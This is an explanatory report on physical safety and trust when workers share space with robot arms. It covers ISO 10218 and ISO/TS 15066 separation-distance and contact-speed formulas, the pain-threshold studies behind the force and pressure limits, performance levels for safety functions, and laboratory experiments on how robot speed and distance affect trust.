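# Safety and trust when people work beside robots

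## Basic terms for robots, safety and trust

In January 2015, a robot arm began handing parts to workers on an assembly line at Audi's car plant in Ingolstadt, Germany. The arm uses a camera to find a coolant expansion tank in a deep box, lifts it with a suction cup and holds it out at a comfortable height, so the worker who fits the tanks no longer has to bend into the box. No fence separates the worker from the arm. Audi's *High-tech on the assembly line* describes a foam cover that softens knocks. Sensors in the foam react when the worker comes close or touches the arm, and cut the power to its motors if necessary.

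A task like this, in which a person and a working robot share a space without a fence, is called a collaborative application. Engineers have to decide how close the robot's arm may come to the person, how fast it may move and how hard it may hit. The worker has to decide, usually without thinking about it, how much to rely on those limits. Research on these decisions uses several terms that mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, and the evidence is hard to understand without distinguishing them.

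### How robots left their cages

Factory robots traditionally worked behind fences, because a heavy arm that repeats a program without detecting people will strike anyone in its path. The word "cobot" comes from an attempt to avoid that danger by removing most of the power. *Cobots* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1999) describes devices that came from a project Northwestern University and General Motors started in 1995. The simplest was a free-rolling wheel under a handle. A computer steered the wheel but no motor drove it, so the worker pushed and the machine could only guide, as a ruler guides a pencil. General Motors built a larger version to help workers take the doors off newly painted car bodies without scratching them.

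The word "cobot" has since changed meaning and now refers to a motor-driven arm built for work near people. Universal Robots' *History of the Cobots* (2016) dates the first sale to December 2008, when Linatex, a Danish supplier of plastics and rubber, put an arm beside its employees to tend machine tools. Universal Robots calls this the world's first cobot, which can be true only in the newer sense. Cobots are still a minority of industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *New World Robotics Data*, counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and more than 600,000 installed that year. The research firm Omdia, cited by Manufacturing Dive, put cobot shipments at nearly 150,000, though the two counts may use different definitions.

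The committee that revised ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to the introduction in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the standard's second part, only an application can be verified as collaborative. This is because an arm may be harmless when it holds a box of tissues but dangerous when it holds a hot metal bolt, and the arm's manufacturer does not know which it will carry.

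The earlier edition of the standard allowed four ways of sharing a space, which Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, list. At the Ingolstadt station they would look like this:

- With a monitored stop, the arm halts when the worker steps into its area and resumes when the worker leaves.
- With hand guiding, the worker holds a control device and steers the arm directly.
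- With speed and separation monitoring, the arm keeps working while the worker is nearby, but slows or stops so that it is at rest before the worker can reach it.
- With power and force limiting, the arm may touch the worker, but the force and pressure stay below a set limit for each part of the body.

The 2025 revision of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists only hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting as collaborative capabilities. It groups monitored standstill with the general means of limiting motion. That makes some sense, since an arm that stops whenever a person enters its workspace alternates with that person more than it shares the space.

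The choice depends on the machine and its sensors. A heavy arm that cannot stop quickly, or one that could clamp a hand against a table, should not touch anyone while it moves, so it needs a stop or a monitored distance. Monitoring distance requires sensors that locate the worker with little delay. If the delay is too long, Pereira and colleagues suggest considering limits on force instead. Real installations can combine distance monitoring with force limits. The foam-covered arm at Ingolstadt reacts to closeness as well as touch, and Audi's *Chameleon tongue and laser scanner* describes research on a protective zone that would travel with the gripper and whatever it holds.

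### Safety, perceived safety, trust and trustworthiness

Physical safety covers what instruments can measure: distances, speeds, forces, and the likelihood and severity of possible injuries. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the robot, whatever the measured risk. Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, give the example of a sharp tool moving very fast close to a worker. Even if the system is fully able to prevent injury, the worker will still be stressed throughout the shift. Perceived safety also varies with the setting. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), a paper on perceived physical safety, notes that people may want more distance from a delivery robot than from a care robot.

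In an experiment by Pereira and colleagues, people's sense of safety came to differ between two arrangements that were both meant to rule out contact with a moving robot arm. One group worked beside an arm that stopped whenever they entered its zone, and the other beside an arm under speed and separation monitoring. The groups felt equally safe after one trial, but after twelve trials over three days, the group with the stopping arm felt safer, possibly because that arm halted earlier and farther away. Speed and separation monitoring cut idle time by 36% compared with the stopping arm. The groups were small and the setting was a laboratory, but the result is a reason not to treat comfort as a measure of protection.

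Trust concerns reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of automation in general, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Many robotics researchers use this definition, as *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) points out. Under it, a worker who watches a robot arm from behind a fence does not need to trust the arm, because the worker has nothing at stake. Neither does a worker who could predict its every movement with certainty.

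Other authors define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying. Lee and See put these in order: beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For a worker beside an arm, the attitude and the willingness are close enough to treat as one, so trust here means willingness to rely on the robot when the outcome is uncertain and the worker could get hurt. Reliance has to be kept separate, because a worker with no time to do the job by hand will take tanks from an arm he distrusts. An observer who counted handovers would wrongly conclude that he trusts it.

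Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, namely how far it deserves people's reliance in its particular setting. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, treat it as the property that makes an agent an appropriate target for trust, and use "justified trust" only for confidence that the robot's actual abilities support. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, require not only safe contact but also that people can anticipate the robot's behaviour and that its appearance and signals give them an accurate idea of what it can do. A robot arm with a friendly face but no ability to see would fail the last requirement, even if people liked it, because the face suggests that it can see.

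In the Ingolstadt scene, each of the four can change separately. If an engineer slightly lowers the arm's force limit, which was already acceptable, a collision would hurt less, so physical safety improves. The worker notices nothing, and the arm deserves the same reliance as before. If the gears grow louder, the worker flinches at each approach and feels less safe, but still counts on the arm to stop, as it always has. If a colleague tells a story about an arm at another plant that kept delivering the wrong parts, the worker trusts this arm less and starts checking every tank, without feeling in danger, even though the arm has not changed. Lee and See include gossip among the things that shape trust. Finally, if a software update makes the camera confuse two tank models once in two hundred deliveries, only trustworthiness falls, because the wrong tank arrives as gently as the right one and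 nobody has spotted the error yet.

Physical safety and trustworthiness are the hardest two terms to separate, since a dead contact sensor lowers both. The literature also disagrees on how the other terms relate. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) lists trust, comfort, stress, fear and anxiety among the alternative terms for concepts related to perceived safety, whereas Akalin and colleagues treat trust as one of six factors that influence perceived safety. Two experiments that report on "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

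### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust matches what the robot can reliably do. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a chart of trust against capability. Trust above the line is overtrust, and trust below it is what they call distrust and robotics papers usually call undertrust. A single level of trust is a crude description, so they add two refinements. Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. A worker who relies on the arm just as much when its camera lens is dirty has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or moments. A worker who counts on the arm to stop, but still glances at the label on each tank, may be better calibrated than an overall score would show.

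Overtrust leads to what Lee and See call misuse, which is relying on a machine more than it merits. The worker stops watching the arm, the complacency that safety engineers worry about, and begins to lean over the box while the arm is coming down. A force limit suited to a forearm does not protect a face. Undertrust leads to disuse. The worker hesitates at each handover, snatches the tank early, reaches around the arm and sets off needless stops, or goes back to fetching tanks by hand until a supervisor switches the machine off. Fetching tanks by hand also brings back the physical strain of bending.

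Most of the documented cases come from other kinds of automation. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as their Airbus A320 crashed, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The claims about robots are more general. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) links undertrust to overloaded operators and overtrust to collisions and damaged equipment, while *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) links them to rejection and accidents respectively. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, warns that a worker who misreads where a robot is about to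 move could collide with it. These claims about robots describe plausible mechanisms rather than recorded injuries.

Trust may also matter little to injury, because good protection does not depend on the worker's state of mind. The monitoring system of Pereira and colleagues, for instance, allows for every movement the person could make, including careless ones. If such protection were complete, an overtrusting worker would be as safe as a wary one. Trust can change the risk only where the protection has gaps, such as a pinch point nobody assessed, a sharp workpiece, a failed sensor or a zone set too small. Pagliarani and colleagues add unclear operating modes and badly communicated hazards, which can encourage people to put their hands in the wrong place or enter at the wrong time. The practical importance of trust therefore depends largely on how common such gaps are in working factories,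 which is an empirical question.

### When a learned model chooses the movements

In a conventional installation, a camera may locate the part, but an engineer programs the robot's movements in advance. The engineer can measure the contact force at the worst point of the path, and the worker learns the path within a few days. Even Pereira and colleagues' adaptive arm kept to a fixed path and changed only its speed, partly so that people would know where it was going. When one participant saw the arm move to one side, they tried to take puzzle pieces from the other.

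A learned model is trained on examples and computes each movement from what the cameras show. Such models belong to embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. Nobody has to reprogram the arm when the box stands at an angle or the tank has a new shape, but nobody can list all its movements in advance. A thousand smooth handovers are good evidence about the next one under the same conditions, but weaker evidence once the light changes or a second person reaches in. This makes it harder for both the worker and the engineer to calibrate their trust. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing learned models under failed observations and ambiguous human movements, and warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials.

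Movement can be easy to follow in two ways. Predictable movement matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. One measure of this is the average log-probability per step that a model of human expectations assigns to the path. Legible movement lets an observer work out the goal early. The two can conflict. For example, an arm that swings wide to show which worker it is serving becomes more legible but less predictable.

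AI-driven robots usually have three layers, although designs vary and some merge the upper two. The top layer is a reasoning model that uses an instruction and camera images to plan the steps, such as picking up a tank, turning, and holding it out to the worker. The middle layer is an action model that turns each step into motion. This is often a vision-language-action model, which converts images and verbal instructions into robot movements many times a second. The bottom layer is a conventional safety controller, which enforces limits on speed, distance or force regardless of commands from the layers above.

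The monitoring system of Pereira and colleagues shows how a bottom layer can work. Before the arm makes any short movement, the controller checks that movement together with a complete stop to follow it. It computes the space the arm could sweep through and the space the person could reach in the same time. If the two overlap, the controller rejects the new movement and carries out the stop it approved one cycle earlier. The arm therefore always has a checked way to stop, whatever movement the planner proposes.

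The guarantees of such a layer hold only if the sensors detect the person, the computation finishes in time and the motors can deliver the braking. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a filter which acts only at the boundary may also intervene abruptly, or degrade the robot's performance, when the planner keeps proposing unsafe movements. A controller that checks distance and force also doesn't account for what the arm is holding. At the same speed and distance, an open knife is a different hazard from the plastic tank.

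Context understanding is the ability to tell what makes an action dangerous in a particular situation, such as who is near or what the robot is carrying. In a fixed application, an engineer supplies this understanding beforehand through the risk assessment. In an AI-driven robot, some of it has to come from the upper layers. Jasmeet Singh of the technology company Infosys told Manufacturing Dive that advances in sensing have already given cobots "real-time situational awareness". But understanding why a person is at risk is much harder than detecting them, and the conventional safety controller was never designed to do it.

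Two questions remain. The first is how the physical limits and trust affect each other, specifically whether a slower or more distant arm changes how much workers rely on it, and whether that reliance changes their risk. The second is whether engineers can test trust and context understanding as safety properties, against a stated limit and with a known failure rate, as they already test stopping distance and contact force.

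## How limits on distance, speed and force are calculated and proved

Engineers calculate the limits for a shared workspace with two short formulas. The first gives the minimum distance between a robot and a person that lets the robot stop before the person reaches it. The second gives the highest speed at which the robot may touch someone. Both appear in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 to supplement ISO 10218. The physics is simple, but the input values are harder to justify because some of them describe how fast people walk and how much pressure hurts them.

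### The gap a robot needs in order to stop

In the specification, ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest distance allowed between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared space. This distance may be fixed or variable.

Suppose a worker starts walking towards a robot arm that is moving towards the worker. The arm keeps moving at the same speed for a fraction of a second, called the reaction time, while the sensor detects the worker, the computer calculates that the gap is closing and the brakes receive their signal. The arm then brakes until it stops, which takes the stopping time. The worker keeps walking throughout, covering a distance equal to the walking speed multiplied by the sum of the two times. The arm covers a distance equal to its starting speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus its braking distance. If it slows down steadily,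 its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so the braking distance is half the starting speed multiplied by the stopping time.

Three allowances come on top. The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand can reach past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor registers it. The other two cover errors in the sensor's estimate of where the person is and in the controller's estimate of where the arm is. Altogether:

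distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + ½ × robot's speed × stopping time + allowances

For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.3 s and total allowances of 0.2 m, the sum depends on the person's speed as follows.

| | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 2 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's travel in 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 0.80 m |
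| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.25 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.09 m. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, of which 0.16 m is the person's travel. Slowing the robot reduces the person's travel as well as the robot's, because the arm stops sooner. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking strength, it stops in 0.15 s instead of 0.3 s, and the distance falls to 0.69 m.

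A manufacturer can measure the robot's share of the sum. The first part of the revised ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and stopping distance. But measuring the robot can't confirm the person's speed, which is usually taken as 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. If the engineer sets the gap at 1.09 m and somebody arrives at 2 m/s, the extra 0.16 m they cover uses up all but 4 cm of the allowances. Above 2.1 m/s the allowances run out, and the person reaches the arm while it is still moving, even if every sensor reading was perfect. Someone who trips or lunges for a falling part could plausibly move that fast over a short distance.

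More sophisticated methods also depend on assumptions. Even the controller of Pereira and colleagues, which allows for every movement a person could make, has to assume a maximum human speed, because a person with no speed limit could reach any point instantly. To guard against poor sensing, it stops the arm when a sensor malfunctions or when the system cannot confirm that it has detected everyone nearby.

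Making a robot stop completely before a person reaches it takes up floor space and working time. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes a compromise in which the robot only has to slow to a speed at which contact is acceptable before the person arrives. The robot in that paper needed a separation of 0.73 m to slow from full to reduced speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) supports combining distance and force limits in this way, because a robot that relies on force limits alone has to assume that contact is always possible, so it moves slowly even when the person is far away. Any such scheme requires a value for the acceptable speed.

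### The speed at which a robot may touch someone

The limit on contact force depends on what is behind the body part. ISO calls contact transient when the body part can recoil, as when a robot arm knocks a person's elbow in open space. Contact is quasi-static when the robot can clamp the body part against something, as when a hand is caught between the gripper and a table.

*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. For both the hand and the chest, the force limit is 140 N in quasi-static contact, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and twice that in transient contact. The limit is not doubled for the skull, forehead and face, and DGUV wants workplaces laid out to prevent any contact with the head.

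*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) shows how a speed limit follows from a force limit. The derivation treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k, which stores energy F²/2k when a robot compresses it with force F. DGUV puts the stiffness of the chest at 25 N/mm, so a force of 280 N compresses it by about 11 mm and stores 1.6 joules. The hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so the same force compresses it by less than 4 mm and stores only 0.5 joules.

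A collision supplies energy of ½μv², where v is the relative speed and μ is the reduced mass of the two bodies, given by 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot). The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, which is why a heavy robot does little harm to a hand that is free to fly out of the way. ISO/TS 15066 makes the pessimistic assumption that all of this energy goes into compressing the body part. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k gives the highest permitted speed:

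v = F / √(μk)

The robot's mass in this formula is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of whatever it carries. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) puts the moving mass of a Universal Robots arm at about 30 kg, so the formula uses 15 kg when the gripper is empty.

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's effective mass of 40 kg. The reduced mass is then 10.9 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 m/s.

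*3D Collision-Force-Map* treats a hand resting on a table as infinitely heavy, because the hand cannot recoil. The reduced mass is then the robot's 15 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(15 × 75,000), or 0.26 m/s. If the hand is free and its mass is assumed to be roughly 0.5 kg, the same formula gives about 1.5 m/s, more than five times the limit for the hand on the table. Adding a 10 kg part to the gripper lowers the limit for the hand on the table to 0.20 m/s.

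These speeds limit only the force of the first impact. If the hand stays trapped and the motors keep pushing, the force can climb past 140 N however slowly the arm was moving at contact. The controller therefore also has to detect the contact and limit the force. DGUV requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

### How well the formula matches a real collision

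A single spring is a crude model of a hand, and *3D Collision-Force-Map* notes the simplification. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared the calculation with measured collisions. For the UR10e, a Universal Robots arm, the calculated limit at one position was 0.26 m/s. The speeds that kept the measured force within the limits ranged from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s, depending on the arm's protective skin and stop settings. For a lighter arm, the KUKA iiwa, the calculation for longer contacts gave 0.16 m/s. Most of the measured safe speeds for that arm were between 0.25 and 0.45 m/s, but in one configuration the safe speed was below 0.2 m/s. The formula was therefore usually cautious, but its margin was small in some configurations and absent in at least one.

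Others object that the formula is too cautious. It always uses half of the moving mass, but an arm's resistance to being pushed back depends on how its joints are bent and on the direction of the blow. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review of these constraints, calculated how much such simplifications reduce the permitted speed. With the mass worked out for each posture and direction, and with no risk of clamping, the average permitted speed at the chest was 1.55 m/s. Using the fixed mass and always assuming that the robot might clamp the person cut this to 27%, or about 0.42 m/s. A robot held to the lower speed would take much longer over each movement, so there is a strong commercial reason to argue for the more detailed model. However, that model requires the controller to know the arm's posture, the direction of the blow and whether anything is behind the person,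 and a mistake about any of these would make the limit wrong.

According to *A General Safety Framework*, the final draft of the revised standard also had a much simpler rule, a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. That speed is close to the limit for a hand on a table and an empty 30 kg arm. But the formula gives 0.20 m/s for the same arm with a 10 kg load, so the flat rule can be less cautious than the formula.

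Pressure must be limited as well as force, because a sharp corner hurts at a force that would be harmless from a flat pad. According to Behrens and Pliske (2019) in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, up to the force limit. DGUV's pressure limit for the breastbone in quasi-static contact is 120 N/cm², so in this model the pressure limit determines the permitted force for any contact smaller than about 1.2 cm². *Safe physical HRI* applied the pressure limit in this way to a somewhat lighter arm with a contact area of 1 cm² on the chest, and calculated a maximum speed of 0.50 m/s. The force limit alone would have allowed 0.58 m/s.

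Because of these simplifications, DGUV expects the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace, to measure the contacts unless it already has good data on them. The integrator fixes a measuring device where a collision could happen and lets the robot run into it. A spring in the device represents the body part, and sensors record force and pressure at least a thousand times a second. If either value exceeds its limit, the application fails. The integrator may not rely on speed or force settings that are not safety functions, and must switch them off or assume the worst case.

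DGUV also calls for yearly inspections and for new measurements after the program changes. For an arm that repeats one path, measuring a few well-chosen contact points may be enough. When a learned model chooses the movements, it is much less clear which collisions to measure.

### Where the pain limits come from

The pressure limits come from a DGUV-commissioned study at the University Medical Center in Mainz. In *Kollaborierende Roboter*, Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. A machine pressed a square plunger, 14 mm on each side, against 29 places on the body with steadily rising force. The participant pushed a button as soon as the pressure began to hurt. A film on the plunger recorded how the pressure varied across its surface, and the team repeated each measurement three times.

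The force at which pain began varied widely across the body. The median was 15 N at the jaw muscle and 58 N at the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand. Differences between people were even larger. At the breastbone, one participant reported pain at 7 N and another only at 133 N. Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's on average, and nearly 40% lower at the breastbone. Age made little difference.

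Across 12,047 measurements, the team counted 16 bruises in ten people, none of them after the first round. The largest, about 3 by 4 cm, followed a measurement in which the participant pressed the button far too late. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary of the project, concludes that the onset of pain is a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but that the results do not readily apply to sick people.

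A committee still had to turn this spread into one number for each place on the body. According to DGUV's guide, the pressure limits are the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so three-quarters of the participants felt pain before the pressure reached the limit. The share was presumably higher among women, whose thresholds were lower. A robot that complies with the standard can therefore cause pain. This does not mean that it would injure three-quarters of workers, because the thresholds mark the onset of pain, not injury.

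The force limits have a weaker basis. They come from a survey of 180 publications, and DGUV describes them as thresholds for injuries below the lowest grade of the scale doctors use to rate injuries. The doubling of these limits for transient contact comes from two older publications. DGUV considers all these values sufficiently conservative and says further research is in preparation. ISO notes in ISO/TS 15066 that it expects the values for power and force limiting to change.

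The Mainz data show why pressure should be measured as well as force. At the breastbone, every participant felt pain before the plunger reached 140 N, the force limit for the chest. That limit is meant for broad, blunt contacts. For a small plunger the pressure limit should apply instead, but this works only if someone measures the peak pressure. Three-quarters of the participants had felt pain at the breastbone by 49 N, an average of only 25 N/cm² under the plunger, whereas the corresponding limit for peak pressure is 120 N/cm². The pressure must therefore have been concentrated in a few spots. An engineer who divides force by area, as in the 0.50 m/s example, could set a speed at which the actual peaks are several times too high.

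The peaks are hard to measure. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, a journal paper on the same experiment, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues found that the peaks varied more within the same person at the breastbone, forehead, abdomen and spine than elsewhere, and they advised caution in interpreting the values for those four places.

The Mainz study covered only slow clamping. To fill the gaps, the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (IFF) in Magdeburg ran three further studies between 2015 and 2019, with groups of 10 to 40 volunteers. Behrens and Pliske, who reported on them, write that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional, because no complete set of verified values existed when the committee published it. Their team used the same kind of pressing device as in Mainz, with both a hard square plunger and a wider one faced with foam to represent blunt contact.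 For impacts they used a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg. It struck each volunteer repeatedly, slightly faster each time up to a maximum of 1.25 m/s, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds, which kept them from tensing their muscles before the blow.

The team's medical advisers refused to allow any tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions and make the volunteer faint. DGUV's table nevertheless gives the neck a force limit of 150 N, doubled for transient contact. The guide also tells integrators to keep the neck out of the robot's reach, which seems to protect people much better than the force limit.

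Other studies share some of these weaknesses. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 people at 15 places on the body, but all were Korean men. The 11 participants in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* were also all men, because the funder wanted to exclude differences between the sexes. This makes the experiment cleaner, but setting a limit for a workforce that includes women requires data on women.

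The onset of pain may also be too strict a criterion. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* measured both thresholds in 40 people, at 29 places on the body. Pain began at 53 to 148 N/cm² at joints, muscles and nerves, while the most that people could bear was 250 to 410 N/cm² at places such as the forehead. These ranges come from different parts of the body, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that robots could often press considerably harder without injuring anyone. Whether they should is partly a question about working conditions, because few people would accept a job in which a machine hurts them several times a day, even if it never injures them.

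All of these volunteers were healthy, had agreed to the test and could stop it at any time. A worker who does not expect the contact may jerk away and hit something else, a risk that no force or pressure threshold covers.

### What changed in 2025

Until 2025, engineers had to read ISO 10218 alongside a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to ISO, the revised ISO 10218 incorporates that specification and puts most of its requirements in the second part, which covers complete applications. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* lists including verified limits in that part as one purpose of the revision.

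The split between the two parts follows from treating collaboration as a property of the application. Part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery, and the manufacturer has to show, for example, that the arm's speed monitoring works and how quickly the arm stops. Part 2 covers the installed application. Only the integrator knows there is a table under the gripper, so only the integrator can decide whether the right speed limit is 0.54 m/s or 0.26 m/s.

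Part 1 also divides robots into Class I and Class II, which have different requirements for the reliability of their controls. For Class I, the standard includes a test method for the maximum force that the arm can exert, presumably because a robot too weak to hurt anyone depends less on its electronics to keep people safe. A separate mandatory annex now sets out the standard's safety functions, which include the emergency stop, the monitoring of speed limits, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. The standard also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can change a speed limit can invalidate all of the calculations above.

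The standard applies to industrial workplaces with working adults. According to ISO's description (2025), Part 2 does not cover service robots, places open to the public, or the hazards that arise when a robot arm travels on a mobile platform. Humanoid robots therefore fall largely under other standards.

### Proving that a safety function will not fail

Even a correct speed limit protects people only if the circuit that enforces it works, so engineers grade each safety function by how often it may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. These grades, called performance levels, come from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the control systems of machinery in general.

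| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

For robots that use power and force limiting, DGUV asks for level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. It also asks for ISO 13849-1 category 3, a design in which no single fault disables the safety function.

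Demonstrating level d by running robots and waiting for failures would be very slow. If a function fails at random once per million hours on average, the probability that it survives T hours without a failure is e^(−T/1,000,000). This is still 37% after a million hours, so a function that just misses the grade could well run that long without failing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per million hours, the tester needs a failure-free run so long that a function at the limit would complete it only 5% of the time. That requires T = −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000, or about 3 million hours, which would take 342 years with one robot running day and night, or four months with a thousand. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. If the design changed, the hours already collected might no longer count.

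So engineers calculate most of the evidence. They start from known failure rates of switches, relays and processors, use two channels that can each stop the robot, and add automatic checks that find a failed channel before the other one fails too. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent and the robot checked both channels every hour, the chance of losing both in the same hour would be one in ten billion. But some causes, such as overheating or a power surge, hit both channels at once. If 2% of failures do this, the rate of losing both is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is two thousand times higher than if failures were independent but still within level d.

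A performance level measures how reliable the control system is, not whether the limit itself is right. A speed monitor at level d would reliably hold an arm to 0.54 m/s even with a worker's hand lying on the table, where the limit should have been 0.26 m/s. The calculation also works best for parts that wear out or break at random. A learned vision model instead makes mistakes under particular conditions, such as an unfamiliar glove or low sunlight, so a second channel running the same model would probably make the same mistake at the same time.

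### What makes a safety property testable

Stopping distance and contact force suggest four requirements for anything else that engineers might want to treat as a testable safety property:

- a definition precise enough that two engineers would agree on whether a robot meets it
- a measurement that gives about the same result when somebody else repeats it
- a threshold tied to harm
- evidence about rare failures as well as average behaviour

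Stopping distance meets all four fairly well. ISO defines it and prescribes how to measure it, the threshold is that the robot stops before the person reaches it, and the performance level covers rare failures of the controls. The main weakness is the assumed walking speed. Contact force meets the four less clearly. Its definition and measurement are sound, and the same performance levels apply, but the threshold rests partly on a literature survey and partly on a quartile of pain reports that differed nearly twentyfold between people at one place on the body. Still, the basis for these numbers is public, and researchers who doubted them could build a pendulum and measure again, as the team in Magdeburg did.

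## Laboratory experiments that change a robot's speed and distance

Engineers can calculate how much slowing a robot arm from 250 to 150 mm/s would reduce the force of a collision, but no formula gives the effect on a worker's trust, so researchers ask volunteers. They usually have people work beside a robot for several short runs, change its speed or distance between runs, and give out a questionnaire after each one. Because every participant works under every setting, differences in temperament largely cancel out.

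In most of these experiments, faster robots made people feel more hurried but hardly changed their trust. Trust may not depend much on speed and distance. Or the experiments may have given people little reason to trust the robot more or less, and their designs suggest that this is at least part of the explanation.

### Steady trust in a small, slow arm

Story, Webb and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test, reported in *Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?* They recruited 83 people in England, 40 from Cranfield University and 43 from the aircraft maker BAE Systems and a training academy at Samlesbury. Participants did a simplified aircraft assembly task with a Universal Robots UR5 arm, which has a reach of 0.85 m. The arm fetched a pipe, held it at a hole in a foam block and waited for the participant to press a release button. Once the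 arm had moved away, the participant pushed the pipe into place and tightened two connectors while the arm fetched the next pipe. A camera tracked the participant's head and hands, and the arm changed its path if it was about to come within a set distance of them.

Each participant did the task six times, with the robot moving at 150, 200 or 250 mm/s and the minimum distance set to 0.2 or 0.3 m. After each run they filled in a trust scale designed for industrial cobots and the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

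Workload rose with speed (p < 0.001), from an average of 12.6 out of 100 at the slowest setting to 12.9 at the middle one and 15.1 at the fastest. Between the slowest and fastest settings, time pressure rose by 11 points and effort by nearly 5, but frustration fell by 5.5. Some participants said they had to keep up with the robot, while ten complained about how slow it was at the lowest speed. At the lower speeds, more participants lost interest and began reading the posters in the laboratory. Story and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum speed as well as a maximum, because a bored worker may not be watching the robot when they need to.

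Trust did not change significantly with speed (p = 0.078) or distance (p = 0.195). If speed had no effect, differences between speeds at least this large would still turn up about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold but doesn't rule out an effect. Average trust was between 42.0 and 43.3 for all six combinations of speed and distance, near the top of the scale, and was highest at the middle speed.

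Trust was about 0.35 points higher at the 0.2 m distance setting than at the 0.3 m setting. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9 points for this difference, so the change in setting affected trust by less than one point. However, participants barely experienced the change in distance.

In every setting, the average distance between person and tool was more than 0.7 m, far above the limits of 0.2 m and 0.3 m. While the arm was avoiding people, their heads were on average 0.1 m closer to its base at the 0.3 m setting than at the 0.2 m setting, and the tool's position differed by only 0.03 m. Three participants said they noticed no difference in distance. Participants could stand where they liked and decided when the arm let go of the pipe. Story and colleagues suspect that this control kept them comfortable.

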